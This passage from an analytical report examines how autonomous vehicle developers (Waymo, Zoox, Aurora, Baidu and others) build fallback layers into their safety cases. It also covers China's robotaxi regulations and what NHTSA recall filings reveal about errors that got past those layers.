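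Others want independent checks on the data. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* quotes Dr. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who thinks policymakers should plan for more driverless cars. He wants the federal government to arrange independent verification and require fuller reporting of crash rates and mileage. IIHS also considers the current system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage in a form researchers can use. According to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026), NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026. Without matching mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate a reliable crash rate from that count.

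Waymo says that anyone can download its mileage and a list of its crashes to repeat the calculations, and that peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. An outside auditor has also examined its remote assistance program. In 2021, Waymo proposed that regulation begin with developers certifying their own detailed safety cases. Zoox presents its framework as a step toward greater transparency and says it will keep sharing its progress with regulators and the public.

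Waymo's reply is convincing on crash data, and researchers can recalculate its injury rate from public files. It doesn't resolve the question of the fallback layers, because researchers can't find out how often the validation layer rejects a dangerous path. An independent auditor could examine the intervention logs and compare them with Waymo's internal targets without making either public.

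## Aurora's safety case and fault management for driverless trucks

Aurora's safety case has a separate branch for faults, so it is easier to see what the fallback layers contribute than in Waymo's or Zoox's safety cases. The separation is incomplete, because an Aurora truck pulls over after a fault using the same perception and planning software it uses in normal driving.

### From the top claim to the evidence

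The Safety Case Framework on Aurora's website, last updated in January 2023, starts from the claim that the company's self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five principles support it:

| Principle | What Aurora has to show |
|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation |
| Fail-safe | The vehicle is acceptably safe when faults and failures occur |
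| Continuously improving | Aurora evaluates and corrects every safety issue it finds that poses an unreasonable risk |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events |
| Trustworthy | The company itself deserves trust |

Aurora divides each principle into smaller claims until a team can support each one with evidence. According to Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021), the fail-safe principle covers how the vehicle detects faults, limits their effects and notifies people. One path down this branch might run as follows. The first two claims are Aurora's, and the other two are illustrations:

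1. The vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads.
2. The vehicle is acceptably safe when faults and failures occur.
3. The vehicle detects the loss of a sensor and responds safely.
4. If the front center lidar stops sending data, the truck notices within a stated time and stops in a suitable place.

Aurora asks for both product evidence and process evidence. For the lidar claim, the product evidence would include the specification, test plan and test results. The process evidence, such as an internal audit of the tests, would show that engineers had produced these with enough rigor and independence.

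Aurora uses the framework as a template and selects the claims that apply to each use. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for driving with an operator behind the wheel, almost 500 for driving without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run. A Safety Review Board of senior leaders can approve a completed case, attach conditions or postpone the operation.

A failed test does not always prevent Aurora from launching. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that when a requirement fails, the company identifies the risk and then resolves it, reduces it or has the board accept it. A finished safety case may therefore include risks that Aurora's executives considered small enough to accept.

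Aurora has published the top four levels of the framework and a 75-page summary of its methods. It has not published the completed driverless case, most of the evidence, the pass marks or the risks its board accepted. In 2024 the inspection company TÜV SÜD spent two months auditing Aurora's safety management system and concluded that the system exceeded industry guidance. The audit is good evidence about how Aurora handles risk, but it did not test whether the trucks meet the claims.

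### A lost lidar on a Texas highway

Aurora's fault management system continuously checks the health of the sensors, computers, software and vehicle. Each check covers something the truck needs for normal driving, such as fresh lidar data. When a check fails, the system assesses how serious the fault is and what still works, then starts a response that engineers chose in advance, such as slowing down and continuing or pulling over. A check that fails before departure can prevent the truck from driving itself.

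Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022) follows one test on a public highway in Texas, with two operators on board:

1. An operator cut off the data from the front center lidar.
2. The monitors detected the missing data and traced it to that sensor.
3. The fault management system judged that the loss could be a critical safety risk and called for a pull-over.
4. The truck switched on its hazard lights, slowed down and began looking for a safe place.
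5. It found a wide enough shoulder, moved onto it and stopped.
6. An operator took control and merged back onto the highway.

Aurora said its trucks were completing dozens of these tests a day, after earlier rounds in simulation and on closed tracks. The tests are convincing evidence of how the trucks handle sensors that stop sending data, which is one of the easier faults to detect. If a stone knocks a lidar one degree out of alignment, the lidar still sends well-formed data on time, but it places an object 200 meters away about 3.5 meters to one side, nearly the width of a lane. Aurora's safety process covers calibration failures, but the company has not published results from tests of them.

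By 2025, a truck with a fault would, if possible, drive to a "preferred pullover" rather than stop on the shoulder. Aurora picks these places in advance on frontage roads just off the highway. If the fault clears on the way, the truck continues its trip. If it clears after the truck has stopped, a remote assistance specialist, who can see the truck's sensor feeds, has to approve the restart.

After a collision, the truck notifies a specialist and immobilizes itself once it has stopped completely. This rule would have kept the Cruise robotaxi from moving again with a pedestrian underneath, as long as the software had registered the collision. Aurora does not say what the truck does between the impact and the stop, which could matter a great deal if someone is caught under a wheel.

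### What is different about a loaded truck

Aurora's trucks cruise at 65 miles per hour, or 29 meters per second. If a loaded truck can brake at 4 meters per second squared, half the rate of a robotaxi in an emergency, and its air brakes take half a second to build up pressure, it needs about 120 meters to stop from that speed, compared with 53 for a robotaxi whose brakes act at once. Braking too hard can also make the trailer swing around toward the cab.

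Long-range sensors help compensate. Aurora's lidar detects objects more than 450 meters away. In slides from May 2026, Aurora (2026) lists a range of 1,000 meters for the next version, a distance the truck would take 34 seconds to cover. If the main forward lidar fails, the truck loses much of this advantage when it needs to find somewhere to stop.

A truck also needs more room than a car to stop on the shoulder. US trucks can be 8.5 feet wide, which leaves 1.5 feet to spare on a 10-foot shoulder, a common width on interstates, compared with 3.5 feet for a 6.5-foot-wide car. The truck and trailer may be 70 feet long, and the trailer's rear corner stays in the traffic lane until the whole combination has straightened out. On a bridge with a narrow shoulder, the truck may have to keep going.

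Preferred pullovers make most sense when help is far away. In the arbitrary units used earlier, pulling onto the shoulder has a risk of 4, and standing there adds 0.1 per minute. Suppose driving on to a frontage road has a risk of 8 because the faulty truck spends longer in traffic, but standing there adds only 0.01 per minute. The shoulder is the better choice if help arrives within 44 minutes. If a technician takes two hours to reach the truck, the total risk is 16 for the shoulder and 9.2 for the frontage road.

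The truck can't always drive that far. Aurora says that after a tire blowout, the system detects the damaged tire, checks everything else and pulls over if it can do so safely. Aurora does not explain how the truck detects a blowout on the trailer, which is harder than on the tractor because the trailer changes from load to load. Its trucks pull ordinary box trailers, refrigerated trailers and shipping containers.

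Aurora therefore relies partly on people to catch trailer faults. At launch, its trucks ran between terminals where the company controlled inspections before and after each trip. A worn tire or a badly closed door is easier to find during an inspection than at highway speed. In its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter*, Aurora also promotes direct delivery to customers' sites, where its staff may not be present to inspect the trailer.

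### Triangles or beacons

Federal rules require the driver of a truck stopped on a highway or its shoulder to set out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, but a driverless truck has nobody to place them. On a divided highway, the farthest device goes 200 feet behind the truck.

In 2023, Waymo and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US trucking companies, to let driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead of reflective triangles. FMCSA denied the request in December 2024, mainly for lack of data, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks* reports that Aurora sued the following month. On October 9, 2025, the Department of Transportation approved the beacons, and Aurora said it would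 drop the lawsuit, Truck Drivers US reported.

The approval was a temporary waiver. It lifts three requirements, which cover where drivers place warning devices, which devices a truck carries, and the use of steady-burning lamps (FMCSA, 2026). Other companies with Level 4 trucks can use the waiver if they notify the agency, and Kodiak Robotics, a rival developer, has done so.

Aurora has also applied for a five-year exemption. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) invited comments on the application in April. The comment period closed on May 15, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). FMCSA then issued another short waiver, covering July 10 to October 9, 2026, which suggests that it had not yet decided on the exemption.

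The opponents have two good arguments. One truck owner, quoted by CDLLife, points out that triangles need no power, so they stay visible after a total electrical failure. With beacons, one electrical fault could both strand the truck and turn off its warning lights, although Aurora's backup power makes this less likely. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association objects that a curve may hide a light on the cab. A triangle 200 feet behind the truck gives a driver approaching at 29 meters per second about two extra seconds.

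Beacons have the advantage of flashing as soon as the truck stops, whereas a driver needs several minutes to set out triangles and has to walk beside fast traffic to do it. Truck Driver News reports that 34 trucks were using the beacons, with no crashes under the waiver. This is weak evidence without the number of times those trucks stopped at the roadside. Measurements of how early other drivers slow down or change lanes for each device would be more useful than a crash count from such a small fleet.

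### The observer in the cab

Aurora began driverless commercial runs between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, using trucks built by Paccar, the maker of Peterbilt and Kenworth. A couple of weeks later, Paccar asked for an observer to return to the cab. Aurora agreed, although Urmson, its chief executive, said at the time that the request concerned prototype parts in the base truck and that Aurora didn't consider an observer necessary for safety.

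The episode shows a limit of Aurora's safety case. Aurora's board had approved driverless operation, but the manufacturer was not ready to have its trucks run that way. Urmson's explanation concerned the truck itself, so it is not evidence that the learned software drove badly.

Torc Robotics, another developer of driverless trucks, is a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, so it has closer ties to its manufacturer than Aurora does. Daimler builds a version of its Freightliner Cascadia with backup braking, steering and power, and Torc supplies the driving system. Shared ownership makes it easier to design the truck and its fault responses together, but it also means the same corporate group makes both and benefits from the launch. Torc planned to start commercial driverless service in 2027, so it doesn't yet have a record to compare with Aurora's.

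Aurora relaunched without an observer on July 22, 2026, using International trucks that the engineering company Roush fits with Aurora's equipment. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) says that a roadside assistance specialist sometimes rides in the back seat on longer routes to help with problems such as a blown tire, but takes no part in driving. A week later, Urmson said Aurora had 25 trucks operating, only a handful of them the new model, and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Paccar still had no plan to remove drivers from its own autonomous trucks.

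The network had grown to ten routes across Texas and into Arizona. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test autonomous trucks in California in August. Days earlier, the Teamsters union had sued to have the state's new rules repealed.

Before the July relaunch, the trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. Observers were in the cab for much of that distance. These are also far too few miles to estimate the rate of fatal crashes. According to Aurora's slides, 5,900 people died in US crashes involving large trucks in 2022. Those trucks drive roughly 300 billion miles a year, which works out to one death per 50 million miles. Aurora had driven less than 1 percent of that distance.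 A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take two and a half years to cover it.

### How much the fail-safe branch carries

Aurora does not weight the five principles in its safety case, and the top claim fails if any one of them fails. The evidence for each principle is a better guide to how much it contributes to the case. In the 2025 safety report, the chapter on proficiency is 30 pages long, compared with five for the chapter on failing safely.

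The proficiency chapter contains nearly all the evidence about the learned software. Aurora tests new perception software on recordings that specialists have labeled, and compares the planner's choices with those of expert drivers. It runs thousands of simulated near-collisions based on NHTSA's categories of crashes. It also stages scenes that its trucks have never encountered on public roads, such as a person lying in the lane.

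In one simulation study in that chapter, Aurora recreated fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and the company concluded that the system would have prevented all 29. If these crashes were a random sample, that result would still be compatible with the system failing to prevent up to about 10 percent of similar crashes. The study also can't reveal new kinds of crash that a human driver would have avoided, because it starts from crashes that humans had.

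Aurora looks for those new kinds of crash through a hazard analysis modeled on ISO 21448. The analysis sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the truck handles them safely. Aurora aims to discover unknown unsafe scenarios, then make the truck handle them safely or keep it away from them. Ice is a known unsafe condition, so Aurora doesn't send trucks out on icy roads. Its example of an unknown one is a truck ahead carrying wind turbine blades, if the developer had never considered that possibility. Aurora acknowledges that scenarios nobody has thought of contribute to the remaining risk.

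Aurora relies on fallback layers more than the five pages on failing safely suggest, because some of those layers appear under other principles. Its invariants and its response to bad weather, which can include pulling over, are under proficiency, and immobilization after a collision is under resilience.

Even so, the fault management system offers little protection against a performance insufficiency, because every health check may still pass. Aurora lists collision avoidance among the truck's ordinary driving skills and does not describe a separate collision avoidance system like Zoox's. Protection against such errors therefore depends on the main software correcting itself, on the invariants, and on the testing behind the proficiency claim.

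The fail-safe branch also depends on proficiency, because the ordinary motion planner plans the path for fail-safe maneuvers. To test this properly, engineers have to combine faults with difficult traffic. Testing 50 faults in 1,000 scenes means 50,000 combinations, which is feasible in simulation but not on a highway. Aurora has not published results of this kind. Its demonstration showed a truck with a missing lidar finding an open shoulder, which is much easier than noticing a driver crouched beside a broken-down car on the shoulder at night.

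## What Chinese robotaxi developers publish about safety

Chinese regulators see much more of a robotaxi company's safety evidence than the public does. City authorities collect vehicle data during trials, and from July 2027 manufacturers will have to submit a structured safety argument before launching a new model. The public mostly gets simpler claims from Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide. Some are architecture claims about what is in the vehicle, such as a backup computer, and others are outcome claims about how often it crashes.

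### Architecture claims

When Baidu launched its sixth-generation robotaxi in May 2024, it advertised ten kinds of redundancy and six strategies for reaching a minimal risk condition. It compared the resulting safety to that of the C919, a Chinese airliner. Pony.ai's seventh-generation system, launched in 2025, runs on four Nvidia Orin-X processors, and WeRide's GXR robotaxi uses two of Nvidia's newer Thor processors.

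Counts like these don't show what happens after a fault. Four processors might split one workload, so that losing any of them leaves the vehicle unable to drive normally, or two might be backups for the other two. Six minimal-risk strategies could range from driving back to the depot to braking at once, but outsiders can't tell from the number which one the software would use after a lost connection. In Wuhan, the cars reportedly stopped where they were.

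A safety argument can rely on a fallback layer only if it explains what triggers the layer, what the vehicle can still do afterwards and how engineers tested it. US developers also leave gaps in these explanations, but Waymo, Zoox and Aurora have each published an account of how fallback layers fit into the overall safety argument.

Much of what outsiders know about Zoox's collision-avoidance system comes from patents and job notices, so a Chinese developer that doesn't mention such a system could still have one.

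### Baidu's ten-times claim

On November 17, 2026, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit in Shenzhen that robotaxis in operation have a safety record about ten times that of human drivers. 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026) and 珠江新闻's *李彦宏称AI的终极价值在应用 无人驾驶安全10倍人类司机* (2026) both report this as a claim about robotaxis in general. The headline of Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026) applies it to Baidu's own service, but the article itself refers only to robotaxis. If Li meant the whole industry, the claim may depend partly on Waymo's record.

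Baidu had already said in May 2024 that its latest driving model was more than ten times safer than a human driver.

None of the three reports gives a measure or a comparison group. According to Baidu's third-quarter results, as reported by 凤凰网 and Gasgoo, Apollo Go drove about 34 million kilometers autonomously in the quarter and more than 390 million in total by the end of October. Gasgoo also quotes the company as saying it was "maintaining an excellent safety record", but the reports contain no crash counts.

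The choice of measure can change the multiple a great deal. Waymo's published results show this for a single company:

| Measure | Reduction compared with human drivers | Equivalent multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that a reasonable person would report to police (IIHS) | 68% | About 3 times |
| Injury crashes (IIHS) | 81% | About 5 times |
| Crashes with any reported injury (Waymo) | 82% | About 6 times |
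| Crashes with a serious injury or death (Waymo) | 95% | About 20 times |

Safety claims also depend on which drivers the fleet is compared with. Li mentioned that more than a million people die on the world's roads each year, but many of them die on rural highways or on motorcycles. A car that keeps to city streets at moderate speeds would have a low death rate by comparison even if it drove no better than the people around it. An average for all drivers also includes those who are drunk or looking at their phones. If attentive drivers crash half as often as the average, a fleet that is ten times safer than average is only five times safer than attentive drivers.

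Baidu's 390 million kilometers are probably too few to support a claim of a tenfold reduction in deaths. Suppose that human drivers on the same streets have one fatal crash every 200 million kilometers. They would average about two fatal crashes over Baidu's distance, and a fleet that was no safer would still have a 14 percent chance of having none. To show a tenfold improvement with 95 percent confidence, Apollo Go would need to drive about 6 billion kilometers without a fatal crash, which would take roughly another 40 years at its present pace.

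For injuries, Baidu probably does have enough data to test a claim that its fleet is ten times safer than human drivers. Its total of 390 million kilometers is about 242 million miles, close to Waymo's 271 million. At the rate in Waymo's human benchmark, drivers would have had about 910 injury crashes over that distance, and a fleet ten times safer would have had about 91. The rate on Chinese streets may be quite different, but a tenfold gap would be easy to detect at any similar rate.

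To publish that test, Baidu would have to release the number of injury crashes, the definition of an injury and the distance driven in each city, along with a rate for human drivers in the same places. It would also have to separate driverless kilometers from those with a safety driver on board. The 390 million kilometers of autonomous driving could include both, and a safety driver may prevent crashes that would have happened with the software alone.

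Crash data for the whole vehicle would be more useful than a description of its backup systems for judging the software that does most of the driving. Li said in the same speech that robotaxis had moved from rules to AI, according to 珠江新闻. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reports that Baidu had unveiled a world model for "physical AI" earlier that month.

### From supervised tests to paid rides

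Chinese cities admit robotaxis in stages. 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (2026), a set of draft rules for the city of Xiamen, defines three of them:

- In road testing, the company tests its driving functions on designated public roads.
- In demonstration application, the vehicles carry people or goods on a trial basis.
- In demonstration operation, they do so as a transport service, still on a trial basis.

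A consultation draft from Shanghai adds full commercial operation as a fourth stage.

Removing the safety driver requires further approval. Shanghai's 2023 technical plan for driverless tests applies to vehicles that have already completed tests with one. It sets requirements for recognizing failures, responding to them safely and carrying out a minimal-risk strategy, and describes how to test each one. A Level 4 car that qualified under this plan should therefore have had some form of fault monitoring and a minimal-risk maneuver, even if its developer has not described them publicly.

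A draft Beijing standard for closed-site tests also covers emergency avoidance, minimal-risk strategies, driverless operation and communication between the vehicle and the cloud. Baidu and Pony.ai units helped draft it, along with universities, a police research institute and what appears to be WeRide's Beijing subsidiary, according to 北京市市场监督管理局's *《智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分：乘用车》北京市地方标准编制说明*. Developers know well how these vehicles fail, but they also have an interest in tests their own vehicles can pass.

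A national pilot runs alongside the city schemes. According to the law firm Han Kun (2023), the pilot's 2023 rules require a vehicle model to get product approval before it can drive in a limited area with a safety officer in the driver's seat. The pilot's official guide requires manufacturers to have dedicated teams for functional safety (the subject of ISO 26262) and the safety of the intended function (ISO 21448). Manufacturers must also understand how to diagnose and deal with faults in the driving system. These requirements cover manufacturers' capabilities and don't show how well their cars perform.

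*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the country's rules, summarizes Shanghai's final rules on trials, which took effect on October 30, 2026. A driverless vehicle must make a minimal-risk response when necessary, and the company must send staff to an immobilized vehicle within 15 minutes. By default, each remote safety officer is responsible for one vehicle, but the authorities can approve up to three.

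That staffing level would help if many cars stopped together. In the earlier example, 100 cars needed help from 20 assistants at once and waited a total of 300 minutes. With one officer for every three cars, working at the same speed, the total would fall to about 200 minutes. The 15-minute rule would be harder to meet, because ten crews that each needed ten minutes per car could start work on only 20 of the 100 cars in that time, even with no travel time.

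Shanghai also requires companies to suspend activity immediately and file a report after certain serious crashes. Cruise, by contrast, decided for itself whether to stop after the October 2023 crash, and kept its driverless cars on the road for about three weeks.

### The mandatory standard

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The government approved it on July 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2026). It covers passenger and goods vehicles and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. TechNode reports that the final text is public.

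The ministry published the approval draft on June 16 and allowed about a week for comments. Under that draft, new models must comply from the effective date, while already approved models get about 13 more months, according to SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026).

The standard requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver and to pose no unreasonable risk to other people. This benchmark is clearer than the one in Li's speech because it excludes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo uses a similar benchmark in its collision avoidance tests.

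Under China's draft L3/L4 self-driving standard, developers can choose their own hardware, including sensors, if the vehicle passes tests in simulation, on a closed course and on the road. Ian (2026), in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*, explains that online reports of compulsory lidar were false.

The draft required a safety case, which Ian contrasts with citing test mileage or the number of cities a service covers. Baidu reported both in its third-quarter results, with 30 cities alongside the 390 million kilometers.

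The final standard still requires a detailed safety file. Before launching a model, a manufacturer must describe what the system does, how its architecture works, what risks it creates and how the design reduces them. Xiao and Ge (2026) report in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* that an appendix on preparing this file is 17 pages long. Backup computers, path checkers and minimal-risk maneuvers would naturally appear in this file as ways of reducing risk.

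Approval involves three checks, according to the translation of the ministry's statement in Zhitong Finance's *The mandatory national standard “Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving Systems”* (2026). Reviewers examine the company's ability to manage safety, then the safety file, and independent laboratories run tests to confirm what the vehicle can do. One test scenario involves an electric bicycle.

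These tests give outside evidence about the whole vehicle, but a laboratory can stage only a limited number of scenes. A robotaxi might avoid the electric bicycle on a test track and still misjudge a cyclist beside a parked van. To catch such errors, the approval relies largely on the developer's own simulations and road tests, as Waymo's and Zoox's internal approvals do.

### When the connection fails

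The rule most relevant to Wuhan concerns lost communication. According to 凤凰网's July commentary on the stoppage, the approval draft requires the vehicle's own system to choose and carry out a reasonable response when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Ian similarly reports that a Level 4 system may not rely on remote assistance to do the driving. TechNode confirms that the final standard covers remote assistance, but doesn't give its wording on this.

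A car that stops in a fast lane has still responded by itself, so the rule's effect depends on what counts as a reasonable response. Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, told Xinhua (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, that a Level 4 minimal-risk strategy is meant to stop the vehicle in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. The standard reportedly allows a stop in the lane when a failure is severe enough, but a robotaxi that has lost only its connection can still detect its surroundings and steer. On this reading, a repeat of the Wuhan stoppage would not meet the standard if a lost connection was the only problem.

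The standard may take time to apply to cars already on the road. The ministry plans to enforce it through product approval, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), but many robotaxis operate under city trial permits. City authorities could require compliance sooner by making it a condition of those permits.

### What regulators receive

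Under Shanghai's consultation draft, a public platform would collect data from trial vehicles, monitor them as they drive and help evaluate them. The data could show how often cars brake hard or begin a minimal-risk maneuver, if companies have to transmit those events. Outsiders have no comparable figures for Waymo or Zoox. From July 2027, national regulators will also receive the safety files and can periodically review a company's safety management.

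Crash investigators may get more detailed records. Since January 2026, another mandatory standard has required automated vehicles to store driving data, with transition terms for some models. In September, the Supreme People's Court said that courts may order companies to hand over complete records when these are needed to determine the cause of a crash. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would also give police access to vehicle data and hold the manufacturer responsible for traffic violations while the system is driving, unless the manufacturer proved that the system had nothing to do with them.

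None of this amounts to publication. In the United States, NHTSA publishes crash reports and recall filings, and Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but Waymo, Zoox and Aurora keep their completed safety cases private. A Chinese safety file will at least be read by someone outside the company who can refuse approval.

The value of that review depends on the reviewers. In an industry report supported by several automotive companies and official pilot zones, 赵, 崔 and 刘 (2026) conclude that China's regulations lag behind the technology, that regulators lack adequate capabilities and tools, and that enforcement varies between regions. A regulator in that position will probably find a learned planner much harder to judge than a backup brake, and the public can't see how the regulator reached its decision.

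## What recalls show about errors the fallback layers did not stop

When a US manufacturer finds a safety defect, it must file a recall report that describes the defect and the remedy. NHTSA publishes these reports, so outsiders can read about errors that got past every layer of a robotaxi. A robotaxi recall rarely takes cars off the road, because the companies own their fleets and usually correct the problem with a software update, often before they file.

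The table leaves out the recalls over hard braking and over Cruise's pull-over in October 2023.

| Problem | Filed | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai: false alarm from a diagnostic check | March 2022 | 3 | New software |
| Cruise: articulated bus | April 2023 | 300 | New software |
| Waymo: towed pickup | February 2024 | 444 | New software |
| Waymo: utility pole | June 2024 | 672 | New software and map changes |
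| Waymo: gates and chains | May 2025 | 1,212 | New software |
| Zoox: car approaching from the side | May 2025 | 270 | New software |
| Zoox: moving after a collision | May 2025 | About 270 | New software |
| Waymo: stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | New software |
| Zoox: crossing the center line | December 2025 | 332 | New software |
| Waymo: floodwater (26E026) | May 2026 | 3,791 | Narrower ODD as an interim remedy |
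| Waymo: freeway construction zones (26E035) | June 2026 | 3,871 | New software and operational changes |
| Zoox: heavy smoke | July 2026 | 105 | New software |
| Waymo: closed freeway lanes (26E086) | November 2026 | 4,488 | No driverless freeway trips until a final remedy is ready |
| Waymo: police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | New software |

### Wrong predictions

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated San Francisco city bus, whose front and rear sections are connected by a joint that bends. Cruise explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) that its software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the car braked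 too late.

Nothing had broken, and the software had correctly detected the rear section of the bus, which the car hit. A path checker could have prevented the crash if it had used the rear section's measured speed instead of the prediction. With the values used earlier for the RSS formula, a car following a bus at 5 meters per second needs a minimum gap of 5.7 meters. If the bus slows to 3 meters per second, the minimum rises to 6.7 meters, so the checker would trigger braking regardless of the prediction. A separate collision-avoidance system that tracked the nearest surface could have done the same. Cruise doesn't mention either kind of layer in its filing or say which part of the software finally braked.

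Waymo's first recall followed a similar mistake. In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backward and sat at an angle to the lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Both cars ran the same software, which predicted the pickup's path incorrectly because the pickup wasn't facing the direction it was moving.

Zoox recalled its software in May 2025 after one of its empty robotaxis in Las Vegas mispredicted the movement of a car approaching from the side and collided with it. A second recall that month followed a crash more like the Cruise crash of October 2023. An e-scooter rider ran into an empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then moved again, but didn't touch the rider again. Zoox changed the software to keep the vehicle still when someone might be close to it after a collision,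 which is part of what Koopman had proposed for Cruise.

Cruise introduced the bus error in a software release on January 12, 2023, ten weeks before the crash. A simple Simplex-style checker that doesn't change between releases gives some protection against such errors, as long as the update doesn't also corrupt the checker's inputs.

### Objects that the car detected and hit

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Its perception system had detected the pole but given it a low damage score, an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. The map also had no hard edge between the pole and the drivable part of the alley.

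A robotaxi needs to tell which objects it can safely touch, or it would stop for every plastic bag and overhanging branch. But a path checker that used the same damage score would have approved the path into the pole. A geometric collision-avoidance system, which treats anything well above the road surface as an obstacle, would probably have stopped the car before it hit the pole, but it would also have stopped for some of the branches.

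In May 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates and chains since December 2022, and Waymo later reported nine more. None of the 16 caused an injury. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions either to how its software detected the object or to how it responded, but doesn't give the number for each cause.

A chain across a driveway is hard to detect. If a lidar's scan lines are 0.1 degrees apart, they are 7 centimeters apart at 40 meters, and a horizontal chain 2 centimeters thick can fall between them. At 10 meters the spacing is less than 2 centimeters, and the lidar should hit the chain. A car moving at 5 meters per second can stop in about 2 meters by braking at 6 meters per second squared, so a backup that reads the raw lidar data could still act in time. At 15 meters per second the car would need almost 19 meters, so braking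 once the chain became visible could only soften the impact.

If the main software had detected a gate and wrongly expected it to open, the error would have been easier for a backup to catch, because the gate was already in the data. The backup would also have to account for cars normally driving up close to a gate before it opens.

These collisions were rare, at roughly one every 3 million miles, based on the approximately 50 million driverless miles through 2024 covered by the IIHS study of Waymo. Waymo finished updating its fleet in December 2024, but its Safety Board didn't decide on a recall until the following May, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". Waymo said the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions, so more could still occur.

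### School buses and conflicting rules

One rule in Waymo's software requires its cars to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and another requires them not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In the fall of 2025, the second rule sometimes overrode the first. Cars that had stopped for a school bus, or were stopping, drove on while the bus was still signaling because the software classified them as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

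Both rules had been in the software for some time. The problem appeared after an August 20 release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The new predictions led the cars to decide more often that they were blocking someone. Waymo links 12 police citations to this behavior but no collisions.

The cars detected the bus and at first responded correctly, so better sensors or a second perception system would not have helped. A collision-avoidance system would have had reason to brake only if a child was about to enter the car's path. The layer best suited to this error is a path checker that enforces traffic law. Waymo's validation layer is meant to do this, but the company hasn't said whether the affected cars had it, whether it covered stopped school buses, or whether it applied the same reasoning about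 blocking that led to the planner's error.

Waymo's remedy prioritizes the school bus when the two rules conflict. Waymo installed it in all affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025, but more violations followed. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that district officials counted at least five after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed the remedy.

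That doesn't prove the remedy was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and a year has passed since. Suppose there were 12 violations in the first two months and 24 in the next twelve. Two-thirds would have come after the remedy, even though the monthly rate had fallen from six to two. If the fleet also grew, the rate per mile would have fallen even more. But every licensed driver must follow this rule, so there is little tolerance for the violations that remain, and some of them may have a different cause.

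The Zoox recall of December 2025 also involved an ordinary traffic rule. Zoox's vehicles could cross the yellow center line near intersections or stop in front of oncoming traffic. A path checker can easily compare a planned path with the position of the line, but rejecting every path that crosses it would leave a robotaxi stuck behind a parked van on a narrow street. The checker therefore has to allow exceptions, and deciding when one applies requires a judgment about the scene.

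### Floodwater and smoke

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that this happened in San Antonio during severe weather. According to NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in.

The planner had the information it needed from perception but chose the wrong action. Waymo responded by excluding more conditions from the ODD, which suggests that the flooded road had been inside it. If so, neither of J3016's fallback triggers applied, even though the car had detected the hazard.

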